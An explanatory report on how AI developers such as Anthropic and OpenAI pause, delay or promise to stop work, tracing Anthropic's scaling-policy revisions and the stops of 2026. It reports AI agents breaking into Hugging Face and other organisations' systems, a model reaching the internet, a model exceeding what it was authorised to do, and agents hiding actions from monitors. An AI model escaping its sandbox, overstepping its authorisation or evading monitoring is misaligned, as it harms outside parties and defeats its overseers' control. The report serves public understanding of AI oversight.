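Several of the items have to be ready before a developer needs them. Good tests for dangerous abilities take many attempts to design, so Bowman wants each set finished one level of danger ahead. A developer also has to prepare for a pause, because nobody can promise how long it will take to make a dangerous model safe, and a company that hasn't planned for the lost income might not survive. Bowman also worries about false alarms, since a company that pauses for no good reason does itself serious harm and loses credibility.

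Bowman proposes checking a company's safety rules with the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who is sceptical of the dangers these rules address. Rules pass if they would make another developer that adopted them behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious to everyone, even if the person in charge there thought the dangers were mostly nonsense. The test is useful for catching self-serving judgement, because rules that leave the important estimates to the company will fail it.

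The list is weakest on competition. Bowman says that staying close to the frontier is perhaps Anthropic's top priority during the preparation stage, subject to possibly very demanding safety rules. A company with that priority will be reluctant to use up its lead, since every month of delay brings it closer to falling behind.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why the basic items matter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, compiled a timeline of the weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The attack began on 11 July. The company has acknowledged that the monitors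 it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Delaying the tests a few days to turn them on would have used very little of any lead and might have prevented the attack.

### Delaying the next model

Anthropic says it is now using part of its lead to delay training a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. No incident had prompted the decision.

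Anthropic is reassigning staff as well as pushing back its schedule. According to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company was also training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

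Security is a sensible place to start, because anyone who steals a model immediately catches up with its developer and can remove the safeguards. The ideas behind a model may be harder to protect than the model itself because, as Bowman points out, some fit into a few sentences and employees will remember them when they leave.

Six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where, Amodei wrote, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is still running smaller capabilities experiments, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

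Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic really delayed training, or how much a delay cost it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are probably best placed to check the dates.

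Anthropic has also begun an experiment with a shorter delay after training. For 14 days after it finishes any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The delay is useful because a developer can otherwise keep a new model from the public while using it to build the next one. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and some research could reasonably go in either category, such as a method that made models both easier to correct and better at programming.

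A delay is more convincing if someone outside management can order it. OpenAI's charitable foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and that nobody at the company had resisted. He didn't explain when or why. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

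### Giving defenders early access

A developer can also hold back a finished model and let defenders use it first. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. If the bank has the model for four months before the criminal does, it may be able to fix most of the flaws the criminal would have found.

Anthropic did this with its Mythos models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news article on a post by Amodei, reports that the company had trained a model of this class by February 2026. The protections against misuse for hacking weren't ready, so Anthropic gave access only to a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences. It released the model to the public in June.

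Amodei revealed these details in October while answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner. Calvin had listed nine of Anthropic's actions, including its enormous computing contracts, as evidence that it was mainly trying to win the race. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied with his own examples, including the four-month wait and turning away companies under Chinese control. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

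It certainly reduced the company's sales. It is harder to say how much it reduced the company's technical lead, because a developer can keep using a restricted model for its own research, and the 14-day rule didn't exist at the time.

OpenAI gave different groups of users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra's abilities. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model with "critical" hacking abilities, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would be able to use them fully. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to give more organisations a less restricted version through Daybreak, the programme it uses to offer its specialised cybersecurity models to chosen organisations.

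Most customers could therefore use Astra for other work almost immediately, and OpenAI could charge them for it. The danger is that a paying customer finds a jailbreak that gets past the refusals. Anthropic kept all of Mythos from the public until its safeguards were ready, which was safer but also kept people from using it for harmless work.

Both methods depend on choosing the right defenders. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that JPMorgan Chase is in both Daybreak and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's equivalent. A large bank is an obvious choice, because an attack on it could hurt millions of people and it can afford the engineers to make repairs. A small hospital benefits only if the partners fix software it also uses and it then installs the update. The defenders' advantage ends as soon as another developer offers a similar model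 without the restrictions.

Early access does not protect against a model that causes harm by itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and at least one of the models behind them had not been released to anyone.

### Deals with rivals and OpenAI's promise to assist

Magma would have less reason to hurry if it could make a deal with its rival. In the earlier example, an agreement that reduced the chance of the rival deploying first from 50% to 25% would cut the risk of waiting from 12% to 8%. Karnofsky suggested that companies might share information, own part of one another or merge. If a rival owned a tenth of Magma, it would make money from Magma's success, so it would lose less by letting Magma take its time.

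Competition law makes such deals difficult, and the exemption Amodei has suggested would apply only in the United States. Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody to ask for one in Europe.

OpenAI promised something more drastic long before it had serious competitors. Its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

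This stop-and-assist clause could be very useful in a race. If OpenAI were six months behind a careful leader, the leader would no longer have to hurry to stay ahead of OpenAI. It might also gain OpenAI's researchers and computing power, extending its lead over everyone else. But fewer independent teams would be left to notice mistakes, which is a smaller version of the main weakness of a single international project.

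The promise has survived, but its legal force is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls this an important concession. But the group points out that the clause isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

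In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that contain no promise to step aside. However, it has not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in August, and the agreements with the attorneys general still apply. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore goes a little too far in concluding from the omission that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

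The new principles contain a weaker idea. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going any further. A company could do that and remain a competitor. In June OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as its guide to building AI, which suggests that it pays more attention to them than to the Charter. In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission, due that autumn, that it still stood by the clause, and to describe how it would carry it out.

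OpenAI has never invoked the clause or publicly explained why not. The wording makes the clause easy to avoid. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and whether it is close to AGI, and the two-year trigger is only an example. The clause also applies only if the rival would reach AGI before OpenAI. While the leading companies are a few months apart, each can believe it will be first. The rival usually has the best evidence of its own progress and has commercial reasons to keep that evidence secret.

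Money and rivalry make the decision even harder. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that in late 2022, when Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, he told his staff to rush out a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. By late 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planning to go public in 2027. Few investors would pay that price if they expected the company to stop competing with Anthropic. Competition law might also prevent two of the largest AI companies from combining their efforts.

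OpenAI could strengthen its promise by naming an outside body to decide whether the conditions had been met, and by specifying what help it would give the other project. It could also ask American officials in advance whether competition law would allow that help. These steps wouldn't remove the commercial pressure, but they would make it harder for OpenAI to claim that the conditions hadn't been met.

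### Asking for public rules

A law can reduce the risk of waiting without a deal by making the rival wait too. If it ensured that nobody deployed during Magma's extra six months, *q* would be zero and the risk would fall to 4%. The company in front is well placed to ask for such a law because it has the most to lose.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Tech Trenches, he wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has set itself.

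OpenAI answered within hours. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people and to have safeguards in place before each further step. Their proposal would limit how powerful AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period would limit how quickly it gets there, so a developer could satisfy either one without the other.

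Both companies would help shape rules they then had to follow. In October, Calvin criticised a draft federal bill that he believed Anthropic was promoting behind the scenes. He objected that it would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous system. Such a rule could protect a leading developer from tougher laws while appearing to be a sacrifice on its part.

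thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection, which concerns the influence that Amodei thinks a leader has over its rivals. thezvi replies that a leading company also encourages others to race towards superhuman AI, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that setting an example still works from there, though less well. The argument turns on how much extra influence the lead brings, and neither of them has measured it.

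An American law would not bind Chinese developers either. Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed all research, the waits for four successive models would use up 8 to 12 months, which could be the entire lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because companies could continue research with older models, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would also get them later. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which would help preserve the lead.

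## Promises to stop, and what happened to them

A developer can promise in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous for the safeguards it has. It would do so early because managers decide differently when they have a product to launch and a rival close behind. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped important work several times anyway, mostly for reasons neither had named beforehand.

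### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to delay training or release if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the necessary safeguards are ready. The developer first names the capability, chooses a test for it and decides which safeguards it would require.

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It could give volunteers with that background a set of planning tasks and let half of them use the model. If the half with the model did much better, the company would have to install filters that block dangerous answers. If the filters took three months to build, customers would wait that long for the model.

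The idea came from METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier systems. METR formulated it in early 2023 with advice from Paul Christiano and others, according to a talk by METR's Chris Painter, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asks developers to state which observations would indicate that it is unsafe to keep building more powerful models. METR hoped these voluntary policies would serve as a trial for compulsory rules.

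Timing the tests is difficult because a model can become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing power.) The tests were also supposed to have a sixfold margin, so that a model would fail them when it had only a sixth of the effective compute it would need to be dangerous. A model that had just passed would then be tested again at four times the effective compute, before it could do serious harm. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict this margin with confidence, and that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to include the margin.

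METR also saw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue despite its promise in this case. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, later proposed similar wording that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if somebody who didn't share them was close to building a more capable model.

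METR wanted the clause to be embarrassing to use. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. A company that broke its promise would at least warn them. But it could give that warning only if it knew when its models had become dangerous, and knowing this turned out to be harder than METR had assumed.

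### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these policies, and by early 2026 another 11 companies had adopted something similar. Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time.

Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". For example, a clearly malicious developer might be about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

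Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate the danger.

Anthropic also relaxed some of the requirements. The first version required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 required only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought this ability, at the level it had originally described, was dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

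In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, ASL-3, because it decided that it could no longer show that its newest models were unlikely to help people make biological or chemical weapons. The same month, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that an attacker was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen copy, which may well be right. But the company changed the standard just as it had to meet it, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it did so because the requirement was mistaken or because it was inconvenient.

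After these changes, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

By February 2026 the company was close to another threshold, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. By then Anthropic had voluntarily begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and its Risk Reports now cover some of the same material.

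### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's official reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do. The old policy would have required, at a later level, security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. Version 3.0 only recommends that security for the industry.

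Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave a more practical explanation. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Once they did, the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. The research institute RAND had concluded that no one could yet reach the highest of its five security levels.

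He thought these unreachable targets were already distorting the company's judgement. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered a requirement that Anthropic couldn't meet, so everyone had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. A Risk Report only has to describe the danger, which makes it easier for employees to admit that it is high.

This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, because a promise with no painful consequences would hardly be worth making. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and asked outsiders to decide whether a model had crossed the line. That would have reduced the conflict of interest but wouldn't have satisfied Karnofsky, who thought a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake even if the model had crossed the line.

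Critics also questioned the idea that a careful developer must keep up with careless ones. One argued in an online discussion that a company is careful only because of what it does, so a company that moves as fast as its most reckless rival has stopped being careful in the way that matters. Anthropic can reply that it still tests more thoroughly and publishes more than others moving at the same speed. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous the models are, and Karnofsky did not think the catastrophic risk from the models of February 2026 was high.

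### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which Anthropic's behaviour depends on its competitors. In two of them, the company still promises to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
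| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay its own highly capable models until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it for a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

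The first two promises don't cover the situation that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are three months behind, but only one of them can show that its model is safe. Anthropic's lead is too short for the first promise to apply, and the second doesn't apply because the other rival can't show that its model is safe. The appendix then requires no delay, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is.

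The new policy also lets Anthropic go ahead when it knows nothing about its rivals, whereas the old one required a delay. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if it found that its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if it finds that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic says that it often won't have enough information to be sure which situation it is in, and will have to use its judgement.

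The second promise could still help if other companies copied it. If three developers had the same rule, it could hold them all to a high standard once they had strong evidence of one another's safeguards. But each could also wait for the others to go first, and then none would ever have to delay. To avoid this, one of them would have to adopt the safeguards without any assurance and let the others check. Karnofsky expected the appendix to do little good or harm, and saw it mainly as a signal of what Anthropic intended.

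Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. In July Anthropic narrowed the definition of that term to exclude a model that speeds up research only enough to make up for a slowdown elsewhere, which also narrowed the circumstances in which the company has to delay. Even so, the threshold may be close. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in an earlier period, though the estimate was very uncertain and used a different starting point from the one in the policy.

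None of the four revisions between April and July restored the old promise. The first made clear that Anthropic may pause in other situations too, and Anthropic now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The company calls this a clarification, since it was always free to pause. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep the protections it still promises unconditionally.

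### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's critics were angriest about what they believed the company had told them before the change. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was committing itself to a policy it couldn't later change.

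Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to give legislators tested practices they could turn into law, and to help people agree on how dangerous AI was becoming. A company could do all of this without an unbreakable promise, as long as it found it embarrassing to miss a standard it had set for itself.

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. To stop people from getting help with biological weapons, the company had to build filters, run them cheaply in its products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and make sure that partners selling its models did the same. Many departments had to cooperate, and most had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like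 the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more people and do more to protect its models, but Karnofsky thought it concentrated too heavily on a few measures. He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic now publishes such targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and is free to change or miss them.

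One early result supports him. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system. But Anthropic judged its own success, and when it set the goal it already thought it knew how to reach it. A target that required the company to give up a profitable release would be a much harder test.

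Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, remembers the original policy quite differently. When he asked Anthropic employees about the company's supposed promise not to advance the frontier, he says, they told him more than a dozen times that those earlier assurances may have been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. He says Karnofsky was always clear with him about the policy's limits, but that other employees never told him it depended on what rivals did.

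Another critic wrote that people had chosen their careers partly because they trusted the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised that so few people had specified who promised what. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a considerable interest in the dispute.

Hubinger, who had publicly defended the original policy, replied to Habryka that its text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the company's later changes to the text were aTheseparate complaint. He added that he had always expected the policies to work mainly by becoming law, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

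Both sides can cite the documents. The policy contained an exception, and Anthropic had revised it several times before 2026. But a reader who saw "public commitment" at the top would reasonably have expected more than a plan the company could replace. Karnofsky says he wishes the first version had given less of that impression. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic let people think the promise was binding and failed to correct them.

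They still think Anthropic was right to drop its promise to pause. They had always doubted that the company would keep it, and they preferred an honest policy. They worry more about other companies, which may use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

### What would make a promise binding

A promise still somewhat constrains a company that can revise it. Karnofsky needed a year, from February 2025 to February 2026, to get the new policy adopted, and its adoption hurt Anthropic's reputation. Such delays and embarrassment are probably enough to make a company keep a promise that requires a small sacrifice. But the larger the sacrifice, the more reason the company has to revise the promise and accept the embarrassment.

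Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. A rule that the Trust must approve any weaker safeguard would make the promise harder to break, and Anthropic could adopt it without help from a government.

Anthropic could also sign a contract to pay a penalty if it broke its promise. By the earlier estimate, losing a tenth of one quarter's revenue to a three-month delay would have cost about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the company thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone could enforce the contract, the penalty would have to exceed $3.4 billion to make delay the cheaper choice. The contract would also need a party able to sue, and a charity or a government agency would be a better choice than a customer, because customers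 usually want the new model too.

A law would be stronger, since a company can't revise it and its competitors must obey it too. Existing laws don't go nearly that far. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but a company can reduce its obligations by writing less into its framework. Under Europe's code of practice, companies should proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, which leaves the most important judgement with them.

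Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises applies to all these methods. Nobody in 2023 could describe in detail what would make a model of 2026 safe, and a company bound by a bad rule might spend years on the wrong protections. In the ASL-3 case, for example, more than nine months after Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out the danger, and after running a large randomised experiment, it still had no convincing evidence that the danger was high. A law that required a complete halt in such a case might well have stopped a harmless product.

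This argument counts more against fixing the safeguards in advance than against fixing the procedure for changing them. A company could promise to announce any weaker rule 90 days before it takes effect, and to have outside reviewers publish their opinion of it in that time. The company could still correct a mistake, but only publicly and after a delay. Under such a promise, Anthropic's change in February would have been open to public argument for three months before it took effect.

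### The stops of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work in the months after Anthropic withdrew its promise. The table is based on the companies' announcements and on reports by Axios, Reuters and other news organisations.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra restrictions, 7 August | OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls | Not announced | OpenAI |
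| First training pause, August | The Hugging Face attack in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Evaluations and training environments, August | Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier environments used for reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic |
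| Second training pause, September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Shelved, with no new date | OpenAI |
| Next Claude model, November | Anthropic wanted better alignment and security | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

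Only the first of these decisions looks much like an if-then commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, had already called for stronger safeguards at the "critical" level. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, it stopped only the parts of its work on Astra that lacked those safeguards. It began releasing the model less than a month later.

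An incident, a worrying test result or a general judgement by managers led to the other stops. This is partly because the companies' thresholds mostly concern what a model is able to do, such as helping someone make a weapon. But the two training pauses followed something a model had done, usually because the company's own computers were badly protected.

A developer could also promise, for example, that if a model gets out of its test environment, it will stop similar training until an outside evaluator confirms that the gap that let the model out has been closed. Unlike a capability threshold, this rule wouldn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous the model is.

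OpenAI's September pause shows why the second half of such a rule matters. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, moved from one system to another and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for an agent to escape while hiding from its monitors.

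These were useful repairs, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. It restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before the announcement, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, disclosed the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. Among other weaknesses, they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

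OpenAI may have given up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a planned product. But it still developed the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which outside researchers were testing by November.

Anthropic's training delay in November is the only one of the stops that was not a response to a particular incident or test result. It is better established than the company's reported pause on releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, but it gives no dates and adds that the company has continued to release new models in recent months.

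Anthropic's appendix did not require this delay, because the company had neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its rivals were careful. It used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. He had also predicted in February that a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look deluded and encourage its rivals. The November delay had no such obvious effect, and OpenAI responded with its own proposal for limits on AI. But the summer's incidents had already changed the political mood, and six weeks is far shorter than the years of delay that Karnofsky feared.

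Anthropic may soon say more about when it would slow down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised, in its roadmap of 19 October, a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, around when the delayed training is due to start. If the framework states what a developer should have in place before a large training run, outsiders can compare it with what Anthropic does next.

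### Attempts to slow down together

If the problem with stopping alone is that others continue, the obvious remedy is for companies to stop together. Employees of AI companies called for this in a letter in July 2026, though they could not commit their employers to it. In September Amodei proposed three steps towards it: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate with each other. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone.

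Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Neither announced a date or a limit. A company gives up little by agreeing with the general idea, compared with agreeing to leave its largest computers idle for a month while a competitor promises to do the same.

Economists use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why such agreements fail. Suppose two companies would each rather both pause than both race, but each would most like to race while the other pauses and least like to pause alone. Each is then better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, although they would have preferred to pause together. A reliable way to check and punish cheating would solve the problem, because it would remove the option of racing alone.

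Karnofsky doubts that the AI industry fits this description. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. They may not be very worried about catastrophe, or may think a pause would keep them in second place, so they would rather race even if everyone else offered to stop. No amount of checking would persuade them to sign, so a government would have to compel them.

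He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, because nobody can accuse it of trying to avoid defeat. This gives a careful company a reason to stay in front, but any company that wants to lead can make the same argument and never propose a draw.

Amodei relies on a gentler kind of pressure, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. thezvi quotes him describing how he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that help with recruitment, such as publishing safety research, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to delay its most valuable product. thezvi thinks even the best companies' standards are badly inadequate.

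On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might find that a company had broken its own rules, but none of these measures requires the company to slow down.

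Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he promised at the signing never to "stifle" AI. This was a considerable obstacle to Amodei's plan, since only the government could easily make every American developer wait. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that in November Amodei asked the government anyway to make his proposed waits of 60 to 90 days compulsory. The rule would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would have to prove that a particular one was dangerous, but it would also delay safe models.

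Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The record of 2026 partly supports him, because every stop in the table was one company's decision. But companies that decide separately will stop only when they notice a problem and can accept the delay. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its models' break-ins, and continued the tests in the meantime.

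Another objection is that people would die because of the delay. Amodei writes that he went into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments for serious diseases. Suppose AI will eventually save a million lives a year, and a joint slowdown postpones this by two months. About 167,000 people would die as a result. With a world population of about 8 billion, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about one in 48,000.

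That is a very small reduction, so people who take the danger seriously will usually accept the delay. Those who reject a slowdown can deny that the danger is real, or argue that a delay wouldn't reduce it. The second argument is stronger if some leading developers aren't part of the slowdown, because they could use the two months to catch up, and weaker if everyone waits and uses the time to fix the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in 11 days.

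## Whether any developer can reach zero risk

A developer that stops whenever it finds a serious fault still runs the risk of faults it hasn't found. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher who thought OpenAI should have to guarantee that its training runs wouldn't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Heelan wrote that any difficulty in giving this guarantee was OpenAI's problem.

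A guarantee of zero risk could mean that a developer's own systems will never cause a catastrophe, or that no one's systems ever will. A developer might keep either promise by luck and never be able to show that it had been safe.

### The developer's own systems

The surest way to avoid the risk from a future model is not to train it, but that doesn't remove the risk from models the developer already has. Thieves could still copy a stored model, and nobody can recall one that people have downloaded.

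A weak model can pose almost no risk of a particular harm. For example, one that can only sort photographs won't help anyone make a virus. Once a model is capable enough to help, the developer has to rely on the model refusing or on safeguards blocking its help. Anthropic expects its protections against biological and chemical weapons to keep working, but says it can't guarantee this because attackers continue to adapt.

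Developers can't prove mathematically that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. Such a proof would need an exact definition of "never contributes to a catastrophe", which nobody has, and a complete description of the people and computers the model might interact with. A programmer can prove that a program always puts a list of numbers in order because "in order" has an exact definition.

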